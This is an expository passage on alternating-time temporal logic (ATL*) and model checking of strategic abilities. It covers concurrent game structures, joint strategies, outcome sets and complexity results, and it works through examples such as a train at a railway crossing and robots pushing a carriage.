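# Model checking of strategic abilities in multi-agent systems and the standard semantics of ATL*

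## What model checking asks, and why temporal logic needed strategies

Alternating-time temporal logic is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about no matter what the other agents do. Its full version is called ATL*. Suppose, for example, that a train may ask to enter a railway crossing and a gate controller may grant or refuse the request. A formula can state that the controller can keep the train out no matter what the train does, and an algorithm can check whether this is true in a finite model of the crossing.

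Edmund Clarke's *Model Checking* describes model checking as an automatic technique for verifying systems that move between finitely many states or have a finite abstraction. Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis in France founded the field with papers published in 1981, according to the introduction to their *Turing Lecture*.

### The problem and its neighbours

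The model-checking problem is to decide whether a formula φ is true at a state q of a finite model M, written M, q ⊨ φ. A variant is to find all the states of M at which φ is true. In *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Penczek call the first problem local and the second global, and treat them as interchangeable because they have the same complexity for the logics that matter here. The global answer is often more informative. At the crossing, it shows in which states the controller can still keep the train out and in which it has lost that ability, for example by granting a request.

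Testing is weaker than model checking because each test shows only the finite beginning of one possible course of events. This evidence is especially limited for claims about ability. If the train enters during a test, one way of operating the gate has failed, but another might have worked. If the train stays out in a thousand tests, it may never have tried to enter. A model checker takes account of every course of events in the model. If a property that should hold on all of them fails, the model checker can return a counterexample, which is an execution that shows the failure.

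Before model checking, the alternative to testing was proof by hand. Emerson recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM that by the late 1960s researchers had come to see a program as a mathematical object, and that one could use axioms and inference rules to prove it met its specification. Model checking also gives a mathematical guarantee, but it computes over the model's states instead of searching for a proof. The guarantee applies only to the model, so it is worthless if the model is wrong.

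Satisfiability is a different problem, in which the input is a formula alone and the task is to decide whether any model makes it true. Suppose a designer wants a contract-signing protocol in which Bob cannot obtain Alice's signature unless Alice can also obtain Bob's. Before a protocol exists there is nothing to model-check, but the designer can still check whether the requirements are consistent. Schewe cites this case in _ATL* Satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-Complete_ and notes that a satisfiability procedure can automate the proof that, under other standard requirements, fair contract signing is impossible without a trusted third party.

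Synthesis means constructing either a whole system that makes the formula true or a controller for an existing system. Controller synthesis is closely related to strategic ability. To decide whether the gate controller can keep the train out, an algorithm has to find the states from which the controller has a winning strategy, and it can usually produce that strategy as well.

### Kripke structures and the logics of time

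The standard model for ordinary temporal logic is the Kripke structure. It consists of a finite set of states, a relation that gives every state at least one possible next state, and a labelling that lists which basic propositions are true at each state. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before it.

Jamroga and Penczek use the example of two robots that push a carriage around a circular track from opposite sides. The carriage has three positions, so the Kripke structure has three states, q₀, q₁ and q₂, marked by the propositions pos₀, pos₁ and pos₂. In each step the carriage moves clockwise, moves anticlockwise or stays in place.

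Four operators describe what happens along a path:

- Xφ ("next"): φ is true from the next state on the path.
- Fφ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later point.
- Gφ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later point.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or at some later point, and φ is true at every point before that.

F and G can be defined using U, since Fφ is the same as true U φ, and Gφ is the same as ¬F¬φ. On the path where the carriage circles forever (q₀, q₁, q₂, q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on), F pos₂ is true. GF pos₂ is also true, because the carriage keeps returning to position 2. FG pos₀ is false, because the carriage never settles at position 0.

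Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions, Boolean connectives and temporal operators. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all of the system's paths satisfy it, so LTL cannot express that something is merely possible.

Computation tree logic (CTL) adds explicit path quantifiers, ∃ for "on some path from here" and ∀ for "on all paths from here" (many authors write E and A). Each quantifier must come directly before one temporal operator. At q₀ the formula ∃F pos₁ is true because the carriage can reach position 1, but ∀F pos₁ is false because the carriage can also stay put forever. CTL* allows a quantifier before any combination of temporal operators, as in ∃(GF pos₀ ∧ GF pos₁), which means that some path visits both positions infinitely often.

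### What "some path" and "all paths" leave out

A Kripke structure is a natural model of a closed system, whose behaviour depends only on its own state. If several next states are possible, the structure does not record who chooses among them. An open system's behaviour also depends on the environment it interacts with. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman separate internal choices, which the system makes, from external choices, which the environment makes. This distinction makes it possible to ask whether the system can choose so that a property is certain to hold, whatever the environment chooses.

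Their main illustration is a protocol for the Gigamax computer that keeps the processors' cached copies of memory consistent. Engineers wanted to rule out deadlock, meaning a state in which some processor a can never again get access to a memory cell. The verification used the CTL formula

∀G(∃F read ∧ ∃F write).

The formula is true if, from every state the system can reach, some path leads to a read and some path leads to a write. But a path depends on the choices of all the processors, so the formula is true even if processor a gets its turn only when all the others cooperate. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility". Replacing ∃ with ∀ makes the requirement too strong, because ∀F read is false if there is any path on which a never requests access, and a processor's own idleness is not a deadlock.

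A two-state version of the example shows that no CTL* formula can express whether processor a is able to obtain a read. In the state *wait*, the system either stays there or moves to *read*; from *read* it returns to *wait*. If a decides what happens in *wait*, it can ensure a read. If another processor b decides, b can keep the system in *wait* forever. The states, transitions and labels are the same in both cases, so every formula of LTL, CTL and CTL* has the same truth value in both, even though a's ability differs.

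The remedy in ATL* is a quantifier that names the agents. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that coalition A has a joint strategy which guarantees ψ whatever the other agents do. The deadlock requirement becomes

∀G(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write),

and in the small example ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read is true at *wait* when a decides and false when b decides.

A designer can sometimes put the missing information into the model by hand. Schewe discusses this with a vending machine that should give a customer coffee on request. The CTL formula ∃X getcoffee is too weak, since it would also be true if the customer's health insurance company could override the choice. A workaround is to add a bit, desirecoffee, which the customer controls, and to require both that the bit can become true and that coffee always follows when it is. This is only partly satisfactory, because the designer has to fix the interface between customer and machine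 before stating what the machine is for. If no correct machine exists, the fault may lie in the interface or in the requirement. In ATL*, the formula ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩X getcoffee is enough. Such workarounds also don't cover every case. A controller and its environment can respond to each other any number of times, and Alur and colleagues point out that requirements with this unbounded alternation have no equivalent in CTL or CTL*.

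Strategic properties are also useful for building systems from parts. A component that satisfies ∃F φ on its own may fail to do so within a larger system, because the path to φ may have relied on a favourable environment. If the component satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ, the larger system does too. It has become more important to know who can control what a system does as more systems contain autonomous agents, "whether representing human users or AI components" (*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, 2025).

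### Where ATL* came from

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (1997) first presented the logic at the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science, under the title *Alternating-time temporal logic*. The journal version of 2002 is the usual reference. By then other researchers had already given game-like readings to temporal formulas, and the article lists four such problems:

- **Receptiveness:** can the system extend every finite safe run to an infinite run that also makes the required progress, whatever the environment does?
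- **Realizability:** is there a system that answers every sequence of inputs with outputs so that a given LTL formula comes out true?
- **Supervisory control:** in a machine with controllable and uncontrollable transitions, can a controller choose the controllable ones so that the machine never leaves a set of safe states?
- **Module checking:** does an open system satisfy a CTL* formula no matter how the environment restricts the external choices?

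Earlier formulations of these problems kept the syntax of temporal logic but changed what it meant for a system to satisfy a formula. ATL* expresses the game in the formula itself, so supervisory control becomes checking ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe, receptiveness becomes checking ∀G⟨⟨sys⟩⟩ψ, and realizability becomes checking ⟨⟨sys⟩⟩ψ in a model that allows all inputs and outputs.

Standard ATL* cannot express module checking, although many researchers long assumed that it could. Jamroga and Murano (2014) proved this in *On Module Checking and Strategies*. They had become suspicious because module checking for the modest logic CTL is far harder than model checking for ATL, the simpler version of ATL*. In module checking, the environment may leave several options open at once, and its restrictions then stay in force throughout the evaluation of the whole formula, including nested quantifiers. Their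 example is a cash machine. Depositing money is possible in principle, so ∃F put is true in the ordinary sense, but it fails under module checking because the machine may face an endless line of customers who never deposit anything. The 2002 article had already classed the two approaches as incomparable fragments of a more general logic. They can be combined, but _On the Complexity of ATL and ATL* Module Checking_ (Bozzelli and Murano, 2017) showed that module checking with ATL* formulas takes triply exponential time in the worst case.

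### How to read the complexity results

Statements about cost in this field nearly always name a complexity class, a set of problems that an algorithm can solve within a certain budget. The budget is a function of the size of the input, here the model together with the formula. From the smallest class to the largest, with n for the input size:

- **P:** the number of steps is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
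- **NP:** for every yes answer there is a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the evidence may be much harder.
- **Δ₂ᵖ:** polynomial time is enough if the algorithm may also consult an oracle that solves any NP problem in one step, and may let later questions depend on earlier answers.
- **PSPACE:** the amount of memory is at most a polynomial in n, however long the computation runs.
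- **EXPTIME:** the number of steps is at most 2 raised to a polynomial in n.
- **2EXPTIME:** the exponent is itself exponential, as in 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

For n = 10, the number 2ⁿ is 1,024, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

Each class contains the ones before it. It is not known whether P and NP differ, but P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, which is provably smaller than 2EXPTIME. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) remarks that Δ₂ᵖ is rare in model checking. It appears in ATL for agents who have no memory and see only part of the state. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) lists this case as Δ₂ᵖ for models with all states and transitions written out.

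A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, which for most classes means in polynomial time. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. A 2EXPTIME-complete problem can therefore be solved in doubly exponential time, but no algorithm solves all instances in singly exponential time. These bounds describe the worst inputs. Jamroga and Penczek caution that they also ignore constant factors, though they remain a good indication of how a method will scale.

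Schewe's comparison of the logics puts model checking and satisfiability side by side:

| Logic | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| CTL | P | EXPTIME |
| CTL* | PSPACE | 2EXPTIME |
| ATL | P | EXPTIME |
| ATL* | 2EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME |

For CTL, CTL* and ATL, deciding whether a formula has any model (satisfiability) is harder than model checking. Schewe proved that for ATL* both problems are in the same class, doubly exponential time. Satisfiability had previously been known only to lie between doubly and triply exponential time. In model checking, the double exponential comes from the formula. For a fixed formula, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, although in the algorithms Schewe considers, the degree of that polynomial is exponential in the formula's length.

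## Concurrent game structures: the models

A Kripke structure records which states can follow which. A concurrent game structure also records how the agents' choices lead from one state to the next. At each state every agent picks an action, and the combination determines the next state. The 2002 definition by Alur and colleagues has six components:

- **Agents:** a finite number k ≥ 1 of them, numbered from 1 to k.
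- **States:** a finite set Q.
- **Propositions:** a finite set Π of basic statements, such as "the train has requested entry".
- **Labelling:** a function π that gives, for each state q, the set π(q) of propositions true at q.
- **Available actions:** for each agent a and state q, a number dₐ(q) ≥ 1 of actions that a can take at q.
- **Transition function:** a function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state q and each joint action at q.

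A joint action consists of one available action for each agent. A state q′ is a successor of q if some joint action leads from q to q′. As in a Kripke structure, a path is a sequence of states in which each state is followed by one of its successors.

Definitions vary slightly. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, allows infinitely many states and calls a structure with a labelling a "concurrent game model". *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) adds an initial state. In _ATL*AS_ (2025), which presents a verification tool, each agent has the same actions at every state. This is no real restriction, because a modeller can give an unavailable action the same effect as one available to the agent.

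The two robots with the carriage make a small first example. Jamroga gives each robot two actions, push and wait. Robot 1 pushes clockwise and robot 2 anticlockwise with equal force, so the carriage moves only if exactly one of them pushes. From q₀ the next state is:

| | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 waits** | q₀ | q₂ |
| **Robot 1 pushes** | q₁ | q₀ |

Neither robot can choose the next position alone, but each can rule one out. If robot 1 pushes, for instance, the carriage cannot move to q₂. Together they can bring about any of the three positions.

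*Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games* (Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga, 2015) describes each state as a one-shot game whose outcomes are states, so the result of each round determines the next game. Unlike games in economics, these games have no payoffs, but a modeller can add payoffs as propositions. Jamroga does this for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with one starting state and four final states whose labels record what each player receives.

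### Three built-in assumptions

The definition assumes that every agent always has an action, that all agents choose simultaneously and independently, and that the joint action determines the next state. Because the choices are independent, any combination of individually available actions is possible. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, call these assumptions seriality, independence of agents and determinism, and argue that each is too strong for some situations.

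In one example from the literature, Adam and Bob are trapped in a laboratory with a damaged container of toxic gas. Suppose first that the gas is certain to leak and that there are two masks. Each man can put on a mask or do nothing, and each of the four joint actions determines who survives. A concurrent game structure models this case well. Now suppose that there is only one mask and that the container may or may not leak. This case violates three assumptions of concurrent game structures. The men's choices are not independent, because either can put on the mask but they can't both do so. A joint action doesn't always determine the outcome, because if neither man puts on the mask, chance determines whether they live. Finally, an agent doesn't always have an available action, because a man who has died has none.

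There are three standard repairs. The dead man gets a single action, "do nothing". Putting on the mask becomes *trying* to put it on, and the transition function determines who gets it if both try. The container, or nature in general, becomes a third agent that chooses whether the gas leaks. Li and Ju see little harm in "do nothing" actions, but they object to the other two repairs. If agents can always try anything, every joint action is available, and saying that two people cannot do something at the same time becomes meaningless. And while it may be reasonable to say that nature makes rain, it is stranger to say that nature contributed something when two people threw a vase out of a window and it broke.

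These objections mostly concern how natural the model is. With the container as an outside agent, Adam and Bob can guarantee something only if it holds whether or not the gas leaks, which seems the right standard. But the repair changes what "all agents together" means, because the coalition of Adam, Bob and the container can prevent the leak, although nobody in the laboratory can.

Standard ATL* keeps all three assumptions, and dropping them also changes the logic. In a standard structure, if Adam can guarantee φ at the next step and Bob can guarantee ψ, the two of them can guarantee φ ∧ ψ by combining their actions. With only one mask, each man can guarantee his own survival, but together they cannot guarantee that both survive. In *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) study the eight classes of models that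 result from keeping or dropping each assumption, including classes where a joint action may have several possible outcomes.

### The train at the crossing

The running example, from Alur and colleagues, has four states and two agents, the train (agent 1) and the gate controller (agent 2). "In the gate" means on the crossing.

| State | True propositions | Who chooses | Actions and next states |
|---|---|---|---|
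| q₀ | out_of_gate | train | stay outside (q₀), request entry (q₁) |
| q₁ | out_of_gate, request | controller | grant (q₂), deny (q₀), delay (q₁) |
| q₂ | out_of_gate, grant | train | enter (q₃), give up the permission (q₀) |
| q₃ | in_gate | controller | keep the gate closed (q₃), reopen it to new requests (q₀) |

The definition requires every agent to have an action at every state, so an agent with no choice to make has exactly one. At q₁, for example, a joint action consists of the controller's decision and the train's only action, waiting. One path is q₀, q₁, q₂, q₃, q₃, q₃, …, where the train enters and the controller never reopens the gate. Another is q₀, q₁, q₀, q₁, …, where the train keeps asking to enter and the controller keeps refusing.

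The controller cannot stop the train from making requests at q₀, but it can deny every one of them. Once it grants a request, the system moves to q₂, where only the train has a choice, so the controller cannot withdraw the permission.

The only way out of q₃ leads to q₀, where out_of_gate is true, so the train leaves the crossing exactly when the controller reopens the gate. To represent trains that break down on the crossing, the model would have to give the train a choice at q₃ too.

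### Turn-based structures and structures with one agent

The train example is turn-based, which means that at every state at most one agent has more than one action. We can describe such a structure more simply with a set of states, an owner for each state, and arrows to the states that the owner can choose. Board games like chess have this form. To represent a game that ends, Bulling and colleagues give every player a single action, "pass", at each final state. Passing leads back to the same state, so the path is infinite even though the game is over.

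Some systems, such as several programs sharing one processor, have no fixed order of turns. Alur and colleagues model these with an extra agent, the scheduler, which picks who moves at each step. Their example is a program that sends messages and waits for acknowledgements, with the sender, the environment and the scheduler as the three agents. The scheduler could pass over the sender forever, and then no strategy of the sender would achieve anything. They therefore add fairness constraints to the basic definition of a concurrent game structure, which exclude paths on which the scheduler passes over an agent forever.

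A Kripke structure is a concurrent game structure with one agent, usually thought of as the whole system. Since no other agent affects the outcome, each action leads to one definite next state, and several actions at a state amount to several arrows out of it. Any concurrent game structure can be turned into a Kripke structure by keeping the arrows between states and deleting the actions.

### Two games with the same paths

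An example by Alur and colleagues shows most clearly how much this deletion loses. It has two Boolean variables, x and y. Process a controls x and can leave it false or make it true, but once x is true it stays true. The environment controls y and can give it either value at every step. The two digits in a state's name give the values of x and y, so in state 10, x is true and y is false.

In the structure S⁺, the environment picks the next value of y without regard to what process a does in the same step, so it has two actions. In the structure S*, it can react to the new value of x within the step. The agents formally still choose at the same time, so the reaction has to be part of the action itself. Each of the environment's actions in S* is a rule that says what y becomes for each new value of x, and there are four such rules. From 00 the next states are:

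| Environment's action | Available in | a leaves x false | a makes x true |
|---|---|---|---|
| make y false | S⁺ and S* | 00 | 10 |
| make y true | S⁺ and S* | 01 | 11 |
| copy the new x | S* only | 00 | 11 |
| take the opposite of the new x | S* only | 01 | 10 |

The table for 01 is the same, since the old value of y has no effect. In states 10 and 11, process a has no choice left, and in both structures the environment decides whether the next state is 10 or 11. Every state therefore has the same successors in S⁺ as in S*, so the two structures have the same paths.

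They are nevertheless different games. In S* the environment can start at 00 and copy x at every step, which keeps x and y equal forever. In S⁺ it cannot guarantee this for even one step, because process a may make x true if the environment makes y false, and may leave x false if the environment makes y true.

The possible paths alone do not determine what the agents can do. The earlier example with the states *wait* and *read* also showed this, but its two versions differed in who decided what happened at *wait*. Here, in both structures, process a controls x and has the same actions, and the environment controls y. The structures differ only in whether the environment can react in time.

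This matters when comparing an implementation with its specification. A common test is whether every path of the implementation is also a path of the specification. S⁺ and S* pass this test in both directions. *Alternating refinement relations* generalises such comparisons to games between components, so one can ask whether an implementation refines some components without constraining the others.

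Alur and colleagues call structures like S⁺ Moore synchronous. The state has one part for each agent, and each agent updates its own part independently of what the others choose in that step. S* is not Moore synchronous, and neither is a variant in which a process b controls y and can make it true only if x is already true or becomes true in the same step. When both variables are false, b can choose the action "make y true if a makes x true now, otherwise leave it unchanged". That action is always available, and only its effect depends on a. This is the same device as letting Adam and Bob try to take the mask.

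### Describing actions by what they leave open

S⁺ and S* differ in the environment's output sets. Ciardelli (2026), in *Inquisitive Action Logic*, defines the output set of an agent's action as the set of next states that are still possible once the agent has chosen that action. At 00, the environment's output sets in S⁺ are {00, 10} and {01, 11}. In S*, it also has {00, 11} and {01, 10}.

Ciardelli proved that a collection of output sets can come from a concurrent game structure with at least two agents exactly when it meets three conditions at every state. Each agent must have at least one set. The union of an agent's sets must be the same for every agent. Any choice of one set per agent must have a state in common, because every combination of actions has to lead to a next state.

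The first version of ATL used a model built directly on this idea, the alternating transition system. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* explains that an action in this model is a set of states, and that the sets the agents choose must have exactly one state in common, which becomes the next state. S* already has this form, but the carriage does not. Waiting together and pushing together both lead from q₀ back to q₀, so q₀ would have to belong to all four of the robots' sets. q₀ would then also be in the overlap when only robot 1 pushes, although the carriage should move to q₁. An equivalent alternating transition system exists, but it needs extra states.

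Paths contain too little information to settle abilities, but a full table of actions can contain more than necessary. Chen and colleagues give an example with two robots at a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to robot b. In one version delegation works, and in the other delegating always closes the gate. Every coalition can guarantee the same things in both versions, since a can force either result and b alone can force neither. Only the output sets differ, because a has an action that leaves both results open when delegation works. Formulas about what coalitions can guarantee cannot express this difference.

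### Why size means the number of transitions

An explicit model is a full table with one entry for every joint action at every state. Its number of transitions is

m = the sum, over all states q, of d₁(q) × d₂(q) × … × dₖ(q).

For the train, this is 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 9. S⁺ has 12 transitions and S* has 24, although both have the same four states and 12 arrows.

A state where k agents have d actions each has dᵏ joint actions. With 10 agents and 3 actions each, that is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so a model with 100 such states has 5,904,900 transitions. An eleventh agent with three actions would triple that number. A Kripke structure with 100 states has at most 100² = 10,000 arrows, one for each ordered pair of states. Concurrent game structures have no such limit, because different joint actions can lead from one state to the same successor. The carriage example has three states and 12 transitions, more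 than the 3² = 9 pairs of states. Turn-based structures stay within the limit as long as different actions of a state's owner lead to different states.

Merging all joint actions that lead to the same next state would not help, because it would make S⁺ and S* the same structure. To decide whether a coalition can force the next state into some set, an algorithm may have to check every entry for the current state. A coalition of c members has dᶜ combinations of actions, and the other k − c agents have dᵏ⁻ᶜ possible replies to each, which again gives dᵏ in total.

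Verification can look easier than it is, depending on how the size of the model is measured. In *Model Checking Abilities of Agents*, Jamroga and Dix point out that ATL model checking takes time linear in the size of the model, but this size is usually exponential in the number of agents. Jamroga compares ATL with CTL. Model checking for both logics is in P when size is measured by the number of transitions. For CTL on an ordinary Kripke structure, it is also in P when size is measured by the number of states, because there are at most as many transitions as the square of the number of states. For ATL, the standard algorithm becomes exponential when the number of agents may vary and size is measured by the numbers of states, agents and actions. Compact descriptions, which generate the transition table from rules, can be far smaller than the table, and the result that ATL model checking is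 in P does not carry over to them.

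## Joint strategies and their outcome sets

The transition function of a concurrent game structure gives the result of a single step. Keeping a train off the crossing takes infinitely many steps, so the controller needs a plan for whatever may happen. In ATL* such a plan is a strategy, and a coalition's plan is a joint strategy. Whether a joint strategy works depends on its outcome set, which contains every path that can occur while the coalition follows it.

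### From a strategy to a set of paths

A strategy for agent a is a function σₐ that maps each history to an action available to a. Since the input is the whole history and not just its last state, the agent can act differently on different visits to the same state. For example, the gate controller can deny the train's first request and grant every later one.

A strategy must give an action even after histories that the agent's own choices rule out. If the system starts at q₀ and the controller denies every request, the system never reaches q₃, where the train is on the crossing, but the controller's strategy still includes an action for that state. Strategies that differ only after such histories produce the same paths. Alur and colleagues define strategies on all nonempty finite sequences of states, including those whose consecutive states are not all linked by transitions, while _ATL*AS_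 defines them only on histories. The extra sequences never occur, so both definitions give the same outcome sets.

A joint strategy σ_A consists of one strategy for each member of coalition A. Agents outside A "can act as they wish", as Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) write in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*.

The outcome set out(q, σ_A) contains a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … exactly if s₀ = q and, for every position i ≥ 0, there is a joint action at sᵢ such that

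1. every member a of A takes the action σₐ(s₀, …, sᵢ), and
2. the transition function leads from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ under this joint action.

We can therefore test a path one position at a time. In the example of the two robots and the carriage, if robot 1 always pushes, a step from q₀ to q₁ passes the test because robot 2 may wait. Staying at q₀ also passes, because robot 2 may push back. A step from q₀ to q₂ fails, because the carriage moves anticlockwise only if robot 1 waits. The outcome set from q₀ consists of the paths from q₀ on which the carriage stays in place or moves clockwise at every step.

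Because the test requires only that some suitable joint action exists, the outcome set of a joint strategy can be smaller than the intersection of its members' separate outcome sets. Suppose that robot 1 always pushes and robot 2 always waits. The path q₀, q₀, q₀, … is compatible with robot 1's strategy, because robot 2 might push at every step, and with robot 2's strategy, because robot 1 might wait at every step. But if both robots follow their strategies, the carriage moves clockwise forever. The joint outcome set can't be smaller than the intersection in a turn-based structure, where one agent's choice determines each step.

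### Three outcome sets at the crossing

Suppose the controller always denies requests at q₁. From q₀, the train can stay outside or request entry, so the next state is q₀ or q₁. From q₁, the denial leads back to q₀, since staying at q₁ would require a delay and reaching q₂ would require a grant. The outcome set from q₀ therefore contains exactly the infinite sequences of q₀ and q₁ that start with q₀ and never have two q₁ in a row. All these sequences are possible because the train can choose whether to request entry on each visit to q₀.

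Now suppose instead that the train always requests entry at q₀ and always enters at q₂, while the controller is free. The outcome set from q₀ contains exactly the paths on which every q₀ is followed by q₁ and every q₂ by q₃. Here are four of them, where the superscript ω means that the states in brackets repeat forever:

| Path | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| (q₀ q₁)^ω | denies every request |
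| q₀ (q₁)^ω | delays the first request forever |
| q₀ q₁ q₂ (q₃)^ω | grants the first request and never reopens the gate |
| (q₀ q₁ q₂ q₃)^ω | grants every request and reopens the gate at once |

On the first two paths the train never enters, although it does everything it can.

Finally, let the train and the controller form a coalition. The train requests and enters as before, and the controller always grants at q₁ and reopens at q₃. This leaves no choice open at any state, so the outcome set contains only (q₀ q₁ q₂ q₃)^ω.

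### What is true of every outcome set

An outcome set is never empty. Every agent has at least one action at every state, so the members of A can take the actions that σ_A gives them while the other agents take any actions available to them. The transition function then determines the next state, and repeating this forever produces a compatible path.

Adding agents to a coalition without changing the strategies of its existing members either shrinks its outcome set or leaves it unchanged. Let coalition B include every member of A, and let σ_B give those members the same strategies as σ_A. Any joint action consistent with σ_B is also consistent with σ_A, so every path in out(q, σ_B) is in out(q, σ_A).

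For the empty coalition, the outcome set contains all paths from q. The coalition has no members whose actions could rule out a path, so the only requirement is that each state can follow the one before it.

When a coalition contains all agents, the outcome set of each joint strategy contains exactly one path. The strategy fixes the whole joint action after every history, and the transition function then gives one next state. A Kripke structure has a single agent, so each of that agent's strategies produces one path.

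The first of these properties, that an outcome set is never empty, can fail when paths are finite. _ATL*AS_ also covers systems that terminate, where a path is finite and ends in a state marked as final. If q₃ were the only final state at the crossing, a controller that always denies requests would leave no finite path from q₀, so its outcome set would be empty. Since any statement about all members of an empty set is true, this controller would count as guaranteeing that the train enters the crossing. With infinite paths, no coalition can guarantee a contradiction in this way.

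### When a joint action has several results

The claim about the coalition of all agents depends on deterministic transitions. In some models, the same joint action may lead from one state to several others. The definition of the outcome set then requires only that the joint action *can* lead to the next state on the path. These models also require every joint action to have at least one result, so outcome sets are still never empty.

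Suppose that the gate mechanism at the crossing sometimes jams, so that an attempt to reopen it at q₃ may move the system to q₀ or keep it at q₃. The joint strategy of the train and the controller, though fixed, now has infinitely many compatible paths. After each entry, the train may stay on the crossing for one or more steps, or forever, so the strategy does not guarantee that the train ever leaves.

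As with the leaking gas container, a modeller can make the mechanism a third agent. The outcome sets of the train and the controller stay the same, and the coalition of all three agents again has one path for each joint strategy.

Determinism also affects the design of logics that name strategies explicitly, such as strategy logic, whose formulas quantify over strategies and assign them to agents. He and colleagues point out that if the system is deterministic and every agent has a strategy, only one path is possible, so a formula does not need to specify "on some path" or "on all paths". The formula does need to specify this if transitions are nondeterministic or some agents have no assigned strategy.

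### The outcome set as a pruned tree

Alur and colleagues describe an outcome set, which is usually infinite, as a tree whose nodes are histories. The root is the history that contains only q. Each node has one child for each next state that is possible when the members of A take the actions their strategies give them, and the child extends the history by that state. If A is empty, the tree contains every history that can occur from q. For any other coalition, the strategy removes the branches that its members' choices rule out. The paths in out(q, σ_A) are the infinite branches of the resulting tree.

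Counting nodes shows how much each strategy at the crossing cuts away. The table gives the number of possible histories from q₀ by length.

| States in the history | No strategy fixed | Controller always denies | Train always requests and enters | Both: request, grant, enter, reopen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 28 | 8 | 10 | 1 |

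In the column for the controller that always denies, each number from the third row on is the sum of the two above it. These are Fibonacci numbers because a history that ends in q₁ can only extend one that ends in q₀.

The tree also shows that some sets of paths cannot be outcome sets, because an outcome set contains every path whose finite prefixes are all nodes of the tree. For example, for every number n, the outcome set of the train that always requests entry contains a path on which the controller delays n times and then grants the request. The set must then also contain the path on which the controller delays forever, since every finite prefix of this path is a node. No strategy of the train can allow every finite delay and exclude the infinite one, so a modeller who wants to exclude it has to add a fairness constraint on the controller.

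### All paths or all counter-strategies?

One can also define a winning strategy using counter-strategies instead of a set of paths. A counter-strategy is a joint strategy for all the agents outside A, and together with σ_A it determines a single path. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a winning strategy as one that achieves the goal against any possible counter-strategy. Whether this is equivalent to succeeding on every compatible path depends on which counter-strategies one allows.

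Memoryless counter-strategies are too few to produce every path in the outcome set. Suppose the controller always denies requests and the train must choose its action from the current state alone. The train has two actions at q₀ and two at q₂, so it has four memoryless strategies. From q₀, these produce only two paths, one on which the train never requests entry and one on which it requests entry at every visit to q₀. The outcome set contains many more, including the path q₀, q₁, q₀, q₀, q₀, …, on which the train requests entry once and never again.

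This difference can change a verdict about what the controller can guarantee. Take the path formula

G ¬request ∨ GF request,

which means that the train either never makes a request or makes infinitely many. It is true on both paths that a memoryless train can produce, but false on the path with a single request. Checking only memoryless counter-strategies would therefore credit this strategy of the controller with a guarantee that the train can break by asking once.

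He and colleagues encountered this problem when they translated a version of ATL* with memoryless strategies into strategy logic. In that version of ATL*, only the coalition's members follow memoryless strategies, but the usual translation gives every agent a strategy, so it makes the agents outside the coalition memoryless too. The researchers solved the problem with a version of strategy logic that can leave some agents without a strategy and then consider all paths that remain possible.

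With full observation, perfect recall and deterministic transitions, the two views give the same outcome set. A path that results from σ_A and some counter-strategy is compatible with σ_A. Conversely, take any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … in out(q, σ_A). By definition, at each position i there is a joint action in which A follows σ_A and which leads from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁. Let the outsiders take their part of this joint action after the history s₀, …, sᵢ, and any available actions after all other histories. This counter-strategy is well defined because the histories s₀, …, sᵢ have different lengths, so no history is assigned two different actions. Together with σ_A, it produces exactly the given path.

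In Laroussinie, Markey and Sangnier (2015), *ATLsc with partial observation*, agents may be unable to tell some states apart, and a member's strategy has to respect this limit. The outsiders' observations make no difference, since the coalition must succeed on all outcomes, including any that the outsiders could not produce with a strategy based on what they see. This does not make the coalition's task harder as long as outsiders remember their observations. The counter-strategy just constructed needs one action for each length of history, and even an agent that sees nothing can count steps. For any compatible path, some fixed list of actions will produce it, though the agent may not know which actions will defeat the coalition. Outsiders that forget their observations, as the memoryless train does, can produce fewer paths.

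The order of choice also matters. The coalition fixes σ_A before the outsiders respond, so a counter-strategy can exploit every detail of σ_A. Alur and colleagues also describe this as a game in which, each round, one player chooses the actions of A and an opponent then chooses all the others. Letting the outsiders see the coalition's current actions does not change the outcome set, because σ_A already determines those actions. The coalition, however, must choose without knowing the outsiders' current actions. For example, robot 1 can keep the carriage at q₀ only by taking the same action as robot 2, but it doesn't know what robot 2 is doing in that step.

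### Members have to agree in advance

Jamroga and colleagues give an example with two drones that measure air pollution in Cracow. Their map has four locations arranged in a square. Both drones start in one corner and end in the opposite one after two moves, and each can fly north first or east first. All four combinations of routes end at the target, so even the empty coalition can guarantee that the drones arrive.

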